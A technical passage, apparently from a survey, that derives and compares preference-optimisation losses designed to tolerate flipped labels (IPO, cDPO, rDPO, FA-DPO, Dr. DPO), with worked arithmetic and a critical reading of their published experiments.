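Here μ is the policy that generated the responses in the dataset, and $P(\pi \succ \mu)$ is the probability that an annotator prefers a response from π to one from μ. This probability can't exceed 1, so the policy can gain only a limited amount by changing, and a large enough β always keeps the change small.

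To train on recorded pairs, let $h = m/\beta$, the change in the log-odds between the two responses. IPO uses each pair twice, once in the recorded order with a target of 1/β for $h$, and once in reverse with a target of 0. The sum of the squared errors, $(h - 1/\beta)^2 + h^2$, is smallest halfway between the targets, so the loss reduces to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\frac{m}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

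Every pair with one label thus has a target margin of ½. In the two-response example, a single label for the second response would raise its probability from 10% to 15% at β = 1, to 23% at β = 0.5 and to 94% at β = 0.1. β again limits how far a label moves the probability, although at β = 0.1 one flipped label still does most of the damage it would do under DPO.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that a uniform target strengthens the training signal for pairs whose true gap is below ½ and weakens it for pairs with a larger gap. IPO's squared error also reacts strongly when the model disagrees with a label. Its gradient is proportional to ½ − m, where m is the pair's margin, so at a margin of −2.2 it is 5.4 times as large as at the start of training, compared with 1.8 times for DPO. If the label is wrong, IPO therefore pushes the model harder than DPO does to fit the error.

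In IPO, if a share $q$ of repeated labels favours a response, the target margin is $q - ½$. Random flips at rate ε multiply every target by 1 − 2ε, so a developer who knew ε could undo the shrinkage by multiplying β by the same factor. No single factor works for DPO, because the correct adjustment depends on the size of each pair's true gap.

### Conservative DPO

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, keeps DPO's logarithmic loss and puts the flip rate into it. Chowdhury and colleagues derive it from the probability of the recorded choice. If the policy is right about the pair, an annotator whose labels flip at rate ε records this choice with probability

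$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m).$$

The exact loss would be the negative logarithm of this sum. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so the following expression is an upper bound on the exact loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

The same formula comes from label smoothing, a standard remedy for overconfident classifiers. Instead of counting a label as certain, the loss counts it as 1 − ε of a vote for the recorded order and ε of a vote for the reverse. Its slope is zero when σ(m) = 1 − ε, which gives a best margin of

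$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

This margin is 2.20 at ε = 0.1, 1.39 at 0.2 and 0.41 at 0.4. If the policy exceeds it, cDPO reduces the margin again, so it stops exploiting the pair at a finite point.

For a pair with one label, cDPO at β = 1 matches Bayes' rule exactly, multiplying the reference model's odds by (1 − ε)/ε, the odds that the label is correct. With an accurate reference model and 20% of labels flipped, this raises the second response's probability from 10% to 31%, the correct answer in the previous section. At β = 0.1, however, cDPO multiplies the odds by this ratio to the tenth power, which is about a million for ε = 0.2 and 3.5 billion for ε = 0.1. IPO multiplies them by 148 at the same β. A finite target margin therefore does little to keep the policy near the reference model when β is small.

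With many labels for the same judgement, cDPO instead underestimates the reward gap. Flips have already pulled the observed preferences towards one half, and smoothing pulls them closer still. For a true reward gap of 1 and a flip rate of 20%, DPO learns a gap of 0.57 and cDPO only 0.34. The ranking is still right, but cDPO moves the policy even less than DPO does.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) raises a related objection. In a simulation with 100 possible actions, the training data clustered around two of them and the reward rose steadily with the action's number. cDPO fitted the preferences accurately, but the most probable action under its policy was in the low-reward cluster, so a system that always chose that action would have done badly. DPO moved probability to the high-reward region. cDPO's poor result is partly due to β, which the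 simulation fixed at 1. A smaller β would also have moved cDPO's policy towards the higher rewards.

### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss that equals the clean DPO loss on average, whichever labels happen to flip. Write $\mathcal{L}(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss on the recorded order, so that $\mathcal{L}(-m)$ is the loss on the reverse order. Robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the reverse loss where cDPO adds it:

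$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(m) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

To check the average, let $m$ be the margin in the order that the annotator really meant. With probability 1 − ε the dataset keeps that order and the numerator is as above. With probability ε it has the reverse, and the numerator becomes $(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal{L}(-m) - \varepsilon\mathcal{L}(m)$. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

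$$\frac{\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2\big]\mathcal{L}(m) + \big[\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\big]\mathcal{L}(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \mathcal{L}(m),$$

because $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon$.

The method comes from work on classifiers, where *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) calls it backward correction. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) shows that, when both labels flip at the same rate, this correction amounts to label smoothing by a negative amount. cDPO and rDPO correct for the same flips in opposite directions. At ε = 0.1, cDPO counts a label as 0.9 of a vote for the recorded order and 0.1 for the reverse, while rDPO counts it as 1.125 votes for the recorded order and −0.125 for the reverse.

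### How hard each pair pushes

The gradients show what this means during training. For all three logarithmic losses, the gradient is DPO's bracketed term times β and a weight. The weights are

$$w_{\text{DPO}} = \sigma(-m), \qquad w_{\text{cDPO}} = \sigma(-m) - \varepsilon, \qquad w_{\text{rDPO}} = \sigma(-m) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the policy already favours the better response in a pair by a margin of 2.2. The recorded margin is 2.2 if the label is correct, but −2.2 if it has flipped, in which case the update pushes the policy towards the worse response. The last column gives the average push towards the better response when ε = 0.1, which is 0.9 times the first weight minus 0.1 times the second.

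| Loss (ε = 0.1) | Weight at margin 2.2 | Weight at margin −2.2 | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| cDPO | 0 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| rDPO | 0.225 | 1.03 | 0.10 |

DPO on clean labels would have a weight of 0.10 here, and rDPO gives the same weight. DPO on the noisy labels no longer changes the model, while cDPO moves it back towards the reference model.

rDPO gets this result by pushing harder on every pair, including the flipped ones. Chowdhury and colleagues say openly that its updates on flipped pairs are more aggressive in the wrong direction than those of DPO or cDPO. The correction works only because similar pairs with correct labels push back.

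Relative to the other pairs, though, rDPO gives a flipped pair less weight than DPO does. At these margins, DPO gives the flipped pair nine times the weight of the correct pair, while rDPO gives it 4.6 times the weight. With ε = 0.4, rDPO's ratio falls to 1.4, so it weights all pairs almost equally. That may be a problem, because Rafailov and colleagues found that training without DPO's weight could make the language model degenerate.

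### Pairs that appear only once

rDPO's average is no help to a pair with one label and no similar pairs. As the margin grows, $\mathcal{L}(m)$ approaches zero while $\mathcal{L}(-m)$ grows roughly in line with $m$, so the loss approaches

$$-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m,$$

which has no lower bound. At ε = 0.1 the loss is 0.69 at a margin of zero, −1.25 at 10 and −12.5 at 100. DPO also wants an infinite margin for such a pair, but its push fades as the margin grows. rDPO's never falls below 0.125 at ε = 0.1, or below 2 at ε = 0.4.

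Researchers working on classification with noisy labels met the same difficulty earlier. *SIGUA* (2018) warns that with flexible models such as deep networks, backward correction can make the training loss negative and cause overfitting, and it proposes a version that prevents negative losses. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* suggests a more cautious correction that mixes the assumed noise model with a noise-free one. For preference pairs, this would mean setting ε below its estimated value.

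Which correction is better also depends on how often an example recurs. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) analyses classifiers that memorise their training data. Loss correction, the family to which rDPO belongs, gives fewer errors than smoothing when most of an example's labels are right, but more when most are wrong, because a classifier trained with smoothing memorises the mistake less firmly. A wrong majority is fairly likely when an example has only a few labels, and with one label its probability is the flip rate. Language models also generalise between pairs, so what matters is how many labels bear on a similar judgement, which is hard to count.

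Applying the same correction to IPO, as Chowdhury and colleagues propose, avoids the unbounded loss. The quadratic terms don't cancel, and the target margin becomes

$$m^* = \frac{1}{2(1-2\varepsilon)},$$

or 0.625 at ε = 0.1 and 2.5 at ε = 0.4. This is the same as lowering β by the factor 1 − 2ε. A conservative version of IPO, which *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* also describes, lowers the target instead, to 0.4 and 0.1.

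### What rDPO's error bound guarantees

Being right on average also has a statistical price. The variance of the rDPO loss on a pair, caused by flips alone, is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,m^2.$$

At a margin of 2.2, the corrected loss has a standard deviation of 0.8 when the flip rate ε is 0.1 and 5.4 when it is 0.4, while the clean loss is 0.1. More data is needed to average out this variation.

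Chowdhury and colleagues extend their bound on parameter error, given in the previous section, to the quality of the policy. With high probability, the expected true reward of the policy that rDPO learns falls short of the ideal policy's, for the same β, by at most the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}\;e^{\beta}}{\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The new factor, κ, measures coverage by comparing how much the features of responses vary under other policies with how much they vary under the reference model, which generated the training pairs.

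| Flip rate ε | Error bound relative to clean labels, 1/(1 − 2ε) | Pairs needed for the same bound, 1/(1 − 2ε)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.6 times as many |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 5 | 25 times |

The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that rewards are bounded, and that each label has the same known probability, below one half, of being flipped independently of the others. The policy must be log-linear, meaning that each response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant for the prompt. This roughly describes training only a network's last layer. The training pairs must also vary along every feature, or the data could not determine some of the weights.

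Developers who train a whole language model don't meet these conditions. For general neural networks, the corresponding bound on parameter error has an extra term that doesn't shrink with more data. The table is still a useful guide to how much flipped labels increase error. When two responses are almost equally preferred, the error in the corrected preference probability grows by the same factor of 1/(1 − 2ε).

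### The 2024 experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO first on IMDB film reviews. GPT-2-large continued the first 20 tokens of each review, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept only pairs with clearly different rewards, 10,000 of them for training, and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, the mean rewards were:

| Loss | Mean reward with 40% flipped |
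|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |

DPO on clean labels also reached a reward of 0.99, and rDPO reached that level by step 200. On the same noisy labels as rDPO, DPO's reward fell to 0.72 at step 400 before recovering. The ranking of the methods is consistent with the arithmetic above. At a 40% flip rate, labels that would be unanimous without flips give DPO a margin of only 0.41 and cDPO a margin of 0.08, while IPO's target shrinks to a fifth of its clean value.

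This test suits rDPO in several ways. The flips matched its assumptions, and every pair was based on the same preference for positive reviews, so errors could average out. Before flipping, the recorded choice was always the higher-reward response, which makes a very large margin correct. At ε = 0.4, rDPO also begins with five times DPO's gradient weight, so a proper comparison would retune β and the learning rate for each loss.

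When they instead trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, the uncorrected method scored 0.78, the conservative loss 0.87 and the robust loss 0.94. Smoothing helped here, though it had hurt in direct training on the same task.

The second test used the HH dialogues without adding flipped labels. The researchers tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4 for rDPO, found 0.1 best, and used the same value for cDPO. They then measured how often a judge model preferred the trained policy's answer to the dataset's chosen one, and how much this win rate improved on the starting policy's.

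| Policy model | Judge | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | Llama-2-13b-chat | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama-2-7b | GPT-4 | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

rDPO did best with both models, and its lead over DPO was larger with the bigger one. This doesn't show that 10% of HH labels are flipped, because rDPO also moves the policy farther than DPO, which might be enough to raise the win rate. Wu and colleagues also tested these corrections, as rivals to their own loss, Dr. DPO.

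### When ε is wrong

The theorem assumes a known flip rate, but Chowdhury and colleagues recommend tuning it by cross-validation, on held-out pairs whose labels may also be wrong. The two corrections respond very differently to a bad choice. If a share $q$ of many labels favours a response, rDPO learns the preference probability

$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

using whatever ε the developer has set. Suppose the true reward gap is 1 and 10% of labels are actually flipped, so that $q$ is 0.68.

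| Assumed ε | Gap learned by cDPO | Gap learned by rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 3.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | no finite value |

If ε is set too low, rDPO corrects only part of the error that DPO makes. If ε is too high, rDPO exaggerates the gap between the two responses, and once $q$ exceeds 1 − ε, the formula gives a probability above 1 and the margin grows without limit. With no flipped labels and ε set to 0.3, this happens for every judgement on which more than 70% of people agree. Setting ε from the published range of 20 to 40% noise is therefore dangerous for rDPO, because much of that noise reflects close calls rather than flipped labels. With cDPO, setting ε too high only makes the margin too small.

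### When the flip rate differs between pairs

A single ε can match the average flip rate but be wrong for nearly every pair. Suppose half the comparisons are easy, with 10% of labels flipped, and half are hard, with 50% flipped, and the true gap is 1 for every pair. With ε set to the average rate of 0.3, rDPO would learn a gap of 3.2 on the easy comparisons and zero on the hard ones, whose labels contain no information. If labels for some type of prompt are wrong more than half the time, rDPO strengthens the wrong ranking.

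Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own flip rate and use the exact loss that cDPO only bounds:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA-DPO}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon_i\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO) estimates $\varepsilon_i$, the probability that a label is flipped, during training from features such as response length. With $\varepsilon_i$ = 0.1, its loss has a gradient weight of 0.09 at a margin of 2.2 and 0.40 at −2.2, where DPO's weight is 0.90. As the margin becomes more negative, the weight falls towards zero because a flip becomes the more likely explanation for the label. The weight is zero at every margin if $\varepsilon_i$ is ½, and above ½ the loss favours the opposite ranking.

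To test it, they used a formula to calculate a flip probability from each pair's content, then flipped the label of every pair with a probability above 0.8. They trained Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, a set of AI-labelled comparisons, and measured how often it ranked clean test pairs correctly.

| Share flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
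| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

rDPO beat DPO up to 30%, but at 40% it did worse than a coin toss. This is what one would expect from a uniform correction when certain kinds of pair are almost always mislabelled, since no correct labels of the same kind push back. With Llama-3.1-8B at 40%, the three methods with no per-pair rate were within two points of each other, at 64 to 66%, and FA-DPO reached 79%.

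FA-DPO's large lead is partly due to the test. The test flipped labels using the same kind of formula that FA-DPO fits, and a model that learns such a formula can reverse nearly all the errors. Human mistakes are unlikely to follow a formula so closely.

Judged by the quality of the written answers, rDPO did worse than DPO and cDPO on one dataset and better than both on another. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, Pythia-1B's answers beat the reference model's in 64% of comparisons after DPO, 67% after cDPO and 58% after rDPO. At the same flip rate on a variant of HH, where chosen and rejected responses differ more obviously, the figures were 27%, 49% and 54%.

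## How does Dr. DPO decide which pairs to trust?

The corrected losses need a flip rate, either for the whole dataset or for each pair. Wu and colleagues wanted to avoid estimating it. Their method, distributionally robustifying DPO (Dr. DPO), uses the policy's margin as evidence about each label. A pair gains weight when the margin agrees with its label and loses weight when it doesn't. A new parameter, β′, sets how unequal the weights are.

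### From weights to a loss

Let $h = \log \sigma(m)$ be the log-probability that the policy gives to a pair's recorded choice. It is always negative, and it is close to zero when the policy fits the label well. DPO maximises the plain average of $h$. Dr. DPO first gives each pair a weight $w$, and picks the weights that solve

$$\max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}[\,w h\,] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\,w \log w\,] \le \eta', \qquad \mathbb{E}[w] = 1,$$

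where the averages run over the pairs in the dataset. The quantity $\mathbb{E}[w \log w]$ is the KL divergence between the reweighted dataset and the original one, so η′ limits how uneven the weights can get. Wu and colleagues call the reweighted dataset the worst case, although it is the one that the policy fits best.

As with β earlier, a price β′ can replace the limit. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives $h - \beta'(\log w + 1) + \alpha = 0$, where α enforces the average of one. The weights are therefore proportional to $e^{h/\beta'}$:

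$$w = \frac{e^{h/\beta'}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{h/\beta'}]}.$$

Substituting them back, $\mathbb{E}[wh] - \beta'\,\mathbb{E}[w\log w]$ simplifies to $\beta' \log \mathbb{E}[e^{h/\beta'}]$. The Dr. DPO loss is the negative of this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{h/\beta'}\big] = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\big].$$

At β′ = 1, the default, Dr. DPO trains the policy to raise the average probability of the recorded choices, whereas DPO trains it to raise the average of their log probabilities. A single badly fitted pair can therefore dominate the DPO loss but can raise the Dr. DPO loss only a little. Suppose the policy gives nine recorded choices a probability of 0.9 and a tenth only 0.001. The DPO loss is 0.79, with 88% of it from the tenth pair, and the Dr. DPO loss is 0.21. If the policy gave the tenth choice 0.9 as well, both losses would be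 0.11.

### The two-pair example

Wu and colleagues illustrate the weights with one correctly labelled pair at $h$ = −0.1 and one flipped pair at $h$ = −1.0, which correspond to margins of 2.25 and −0.54. They use β′ = 0.1, which gives nearly all the weight to the correct pair. The table extends the example to other values of β′. Its last two columns multiply each weight by σ(−m), the factor already in DPO's gradient, to show how strongly each pair influences the policy.

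| β′ | Weight of correct pair | Weight of flipped pair | Push from correct pair | Push from flipped pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Infinite (DPO) | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

At β′ = 1, the flipped pair has less than half the weight of the correct one but still has 2.7 times as much effect on the update. This is because DPO's own factor is more than six times as large for the flipped pair, and the new weight only partly offsets that.

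The combined push is proportional to $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\,\sigma(-m)$, which peaks at a margin of $\log(1/\beta')$. At β′ = 1, the policy learns most from pairs on which it is undecided. At β′ = 0.5, the peak moves to pairs where the policy already agrees with the label by a margin of 0.69, and at β′ = 2, to pairs where it disagrees by the same amount. DPO pushes nine times as hard on a pair with a margin of −2.2 as on one with a margin of 2.2. With Dr. DPO, this ratio is three at β′ = 2, one at β′ = 1, and one ninth at β′ = 0.5.

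At the start of training every margin is zero, so all the weights equal one and Dr. DPO is the same as DPO. The weights can distinguish between pairs only after the policy has learnt something from the rest of the data.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) groups Dr. DPO with cDPO and rDPO as a global correction that treats every comparison alike. Dr. DPO's parameter is global, but its weights differ between pairs. No weight falls below zero, so Dr. DPO cannot reverse a label. Whether flipped pairs keep too much influence is disputed.

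### What each end of β′ does

For a large β′ the loss is approximately

$$-\mathbb{E}[h] - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h)}{2\beta'},$$

which is the DPO loss minus a small term that grows as the policy fits some pairs much better than others. As β′ approaches zero, only the best-fitted pair counts. That pair has little left to teach, so training slows down. In the two-pair example, the pushes add up to 0.73 under DPO but only 0.19 at β′ = 0.1.

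Wu and colleagues say that β′ balances exploration and exploitation of the preferences, but they don't say whether a large β′ favours one or the other. They call β′ = 0.5 conservative and β′ = 2 risk-tolerant. The policy trains hardest on labels that contradict its own rankings when β′ is large, and hardly uses those labels when β′ is small. If exploitation means fitting the recorded labels closely, then a large β′ favours exploitation, and a small β′ favours offline exploration because it lets the policy keep rankings that the labels contradict. Someone used to bandit problems could reasonably say the opposite, since a learner that discounts surprising results is relying on its existing estimates.

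This applies equally to correct labels on hard pairs, because the weight depends only on the margin. Suppose the policy ranks 65% of pairs correctly, and 20% of labels are flipped independently of its mistakes. The policy then disagrees with 41% of the labels. In 28% of all pairs the label is right and the policy is wrong, and in 13% the label is flipped and the policy is right. About two thirds of the labels it disagrees with are therefore correct. Flipped labels outnumber correct ones in this group only when the policy is more accurate than the labels, which here means above 80%. A strong disagreement is better evidence of a flip than a weak one, provided the policy is most confident where it is right.

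Flipped labels that agree with the policy's mistakes also gain weight, which makes systematic errors a particular problem. If annotators favour long answers, the policy may learn that bias early, and the correct labels that contradict it then lose weight. Deliberate flips could work the same way. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers attackers who try to steer the policy by choosing which labels to flip, and observes that existing work on robust DPO mainly addresses random errors or shifts in the distribution of preferences.

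### When many labels bear on one judgement

Random flips shrink the reward gap that DPO learns, and Dr. DPO stretches it again. If a share $q$ of many labels favours a response, the pairs concerned contribute $q\,\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'} + (1-q)\,\sigma(-m)^{1/\beta'}$ to the average inside the logarithm. For β′ above 1, this is largest at

$$m^* = \frac{\beta'}{\beta'-1}\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

DPO's margin is the logarithm alone, so Dr. DPO with β′ = 2 doubles it. If the true gap is 1 and 20% of labels are flipped, DPO learns a gap of 0.57, and a β′ of about 2.3 would restore it to 1. With 40% flipped, β′ would need to be about 1.2. The correct β′ is smaller when more labels are flipped, but as with β, no single value is correct for every gap.

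At β′ = 1 or below, the margin that minimises the loss is infinite whenever one response has a majority. Even if only 51 of 100 labels favour a response, the loss keeps falling as the policy gives it more probability. Long enough training would erase close calls and minority preferences, a danger that Liang and colleagues tried to limit in their own loss.

When β′ is below 1, the policy can also get stuck preferring the response that most labels oppose. Suppose β′ is 0.5 and 80% of labels favour response A, but training on other pairs has led the policy to favour B by a margin of more than 1.39. The labels for A then have so little weight that the minority for B outweighs them, and further training strengthens the preference for B. A policy that starts from a margin of zero will move towards A, so the problem arises only if generalisation from other pairs first pushes the margin past the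 threshold.

### Weights within a batch

The theory uses an average over the whole dataset, but language models are trained on small batches. In Wu and colleagues' code, which adds one line to DPO, the average inside the logarithm covers only the current batch. A pair's weight therefore depends on the other pairs in its batch, and a badly labelled pair can gain weight because the others have lower values of $h$. In a batch of two at β′ = 1, the pair with $h$ = −1.0 has a weight of 0.58 if the other pair is at −0.1, but 1.76 if the other is at −3.0.

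With one pair in the batch, the exponential and the logarithm cancel and the loss is exactly DPO's. When memory is limited, developers often split a batch into smaller pieces and add up the gradients. If their code computes the weights separately within each piece, Dr. DPO behaves more like DPO at the same β′, so a β′ value tuned on one hardware set-up may not suit another.

### The generalisation bound

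Wu and colleagues also give a theorem about an ideal version of the dataset, in which every ranking is right. It says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss on that dataset is no more than the Dr. DPO loss on $N$ training pairs plus

$$\frac{2cK}{N-1+K}\sqrt{\frac{N}{2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}}, \qquad K = e^{(b-a)/\beta'}.$$

Here $h$ lies between $a$ and $b$, and $c$ is the largest absolute value of $h$. (The paper prints $b$ in place of $c$, which can't be right, because $h$ is never positive and the allowance would be zero or negative.)

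A smaller β′ raises $K$ steeply. If the policy's probabilities for the recorded choices range from 1% to 100%, $K$ is 100 at β′ = 1 and 10,000 at β′ = 0.5. With many pairs, the allowance is roughly proportional to $K/\sqrt{N}$, so halving β′ from 1 to 0.5 would require about 10,000 times as many pairs to keep the allowance the same. That figure is far too pessimistic for choosing a dataset size, but a smaller β′ does make the result more sensitive to chance, because it concentrates the weight on fewer pairs.

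The first part of the theorem has a more serious problem. Its proof puts an upper limit on the average of $h$, but $h$ is a log-likelihood, so this is a lower limit on the loss. In the two-pair example, the Dr. DPO loss at β′ = 1 is 0.45, while the ordinary loss on the unweighted pairs is 0.55. The theorem covers the unweighted dataset, so the Dr. DPO loss can't be an upper bound for every dataset it covers, however large $N$ is, and the case for the method has to come from experiments.

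### The 2024 experiments

Wu and colleagues ran their main test on the HH dialogues with the language model Pythia-2.8B. They fine-tuned it for one pass through the data, then trained it for one more pass with each preference loss, at β = 0.1 and β′ = 1. Before the second stage, they randomly swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 0 to 40% of pairs.

The experiments used two measures. Preference accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the policy's implicit reward is higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. For single-turn dialogues, the win rate is how often GPT-4 prefers the policy's answer to the dataset's chosen response.

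| Share flipped | DPO accuracy | rDPO accuracy | Dr. DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | rDPO win rate | Dr. DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.63% | 64.37% | 66.22% | 54.36% | 52.15% | 56.67% |
| 10% | 62.27% | 62.72% | 65.38% | | | |
| 20% | 61.28% | 62.53% | 64.19% | | | |
| 30% | 58.54% | 60.56% | 62.65% | | | |
| 40% | 55.23% | 57.11% | 58.83% | 49.00% | 53.54% | 61.65% |

Dr. DPO has the highest accuracy at every flip rate. But the flips lower its accuracy by 7.4 points, not much less than DPO's drop of 8.4 points. Most of its lead at a 40% flip rate was already there at 0%.

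The form of the loss may explain Dr. DPO's lead at 0%, which Wu and colleagues took as evidence of errors in the original HH labels. At β′ = 1 the policy maximises the average of σ(m), a smooth version of the share of pairs ranked correctly. Dr. DPO therefore trains on something close to the test metric, so it could score higher even if the labels were perfect.

Dr. DPO also did better in their other tests. On Llama2-13B, its win rate was 63.67%, against 60.54% for rDPO, 59.05% for DPO and 53.52% for cDPO. On TL;DR summaries, it won 62% of comparisons when the model always picked the most likely next token, and DPO won 45%. When they masked or replaced 5 to 15% of the tokens in HH to make the data ambiguous, its lead in accuracy was only 0.4 to 1.8 points. On HH with 40% of the pairs flipped, Dr. DPO diverged less from the reference model than DPO did (7.96 against 8.32), so a larger shift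 from that model doesn't explain its gains there.

They also varied β′ and found that the value with the best accuracy fell as the flip rate rose. This fits the formula for $m^*$, in which heavier noise needs a stronger stretch. They recommend β′ = 1 as a default for all noise levels but accept that some applications will need tuning.

### A win rate that rises with errors

Dr. DPO's win rate was five points higher with 40% of labels flipped than with none. Ignoring bad labels could at best restore the win rate a policy reaches on clean data, so resistance to noise can't explain the rise. The rise accounts for 4.98 points of Dr. DPO's 12.65-point lead over DPO at 40% flips, which is the paper's headline comparison. Another 5.36 points came from DPO getting worse, and the remaining 2.31 existed without flips.

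rDPO's win rate also rose, by 1.4 points. When Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, set to 0.7, win rates rose from 48.30% to 48.49% for DPO, from 51.20% to 52.39% for IPO and from 53.62% to 56.71% for Dr. DPO. Only cDPO's win rate fell. Preference accuracy, by contrast, dropped by six to nine points for DPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO.

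This win rate is probably a weak measure of how well a policy has learnt the labels. GPT-4 compares the policy's answers with the responses that HH records as chosen, which are often poor, and it may favour qualities that the HH annotators didn't. A policy that has learnt fewer of the annotators' preferences could therefore win more often. The differences in win rate may also be partly due to chance, since the paper gives one figure per condition with no margin of error. If the test used 300 prompts, for example, the standard error of a difference between two win rates would be about four percentage points.

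Newer papers contain the same pattern. Luo and colleagues report that their method beats DPO trained on clean labels, and that its win rate doesn't fall as the flip rate grows from 10% to 30%. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared several methods with DPO trained on clean labels, using the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark. ROPO, Liang and colleagues' method, had a win rate of 55% with 10% of labels flipped, 65% with 20% and 57% with 30%. With so few prompts, differences of that size can easily be due to chance.

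### Later results on newer models

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable later test in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. They tuned each method's parameters, trained two newer models on the helpful part of HH and on TL;DR, and had GPT-5 compare the trained models' answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model.

| Model and data | DPO win rate at 0%, 20% and 40% flipped | Dr. DPO win rate at 0%, 20% and 40% flipped |
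|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH | 85.4%, 80.4%, 69.8% | 88.2%, 88.2%, 81.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 72.2%, 64.6%, 56.1% | 86.8%, 84.3%, 82.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH | 75.4%, 68.2%, 58.2% | 80.2%, 77.7%, 68.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 73.9%, 65.4%, 54.5% | 82.9%, 80.1%, 70.5% |

Dr. DPO did better than DPO in all twelve comparisons. As expected, it did worse at 40% noise than at 0% in every row, so the rise in the 2024 win rate did not recur. On average it finished slightly ahead of rDPO and slightly behind Wang and colleagues' own loss. That loss uses one flip rate for all pairs and is the exact likelihood that cDPO only bounds.

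Dr. DPO's advantage over DPO nearly vanished for 8-billion-parameter models trained on UltraFeedback without added flips. Dr. DPO won 65.8% of comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B and 56.5% on Qwen-3-8B, while DPO won 65.4% and 56.3%. rDPO did better than both, with 72.1% and 58.3%.

Cho and colleagues found little benefit either. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on up to four datasets with fixed settings, and used a reward model to compare the answers with those of DPO trained on the same data. Over 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, Dr. DPO's mean win rate was 50.3%, which is level with DPO. With 30% of labels flipped, it reached 54.3% on one dataset and 51.9% on another, partly because the DPO baseline got worse. Against DPO trained on clean labels, the win rate of a smaller Qwen model trained with Dr. DPO fell from 51% at a 5% flip rate to 34% at 30%.

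A third test used much heavier noise. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) introduces DPO-PRO, another robust variant, and compares it with DPO and Dr. DPO at flip probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6. At 0.6, every version of DPO-PRO got higher reward-model scores than DPO and Dr. DPO. But most labels are then wrong, so a method may score well just by learning less from them.

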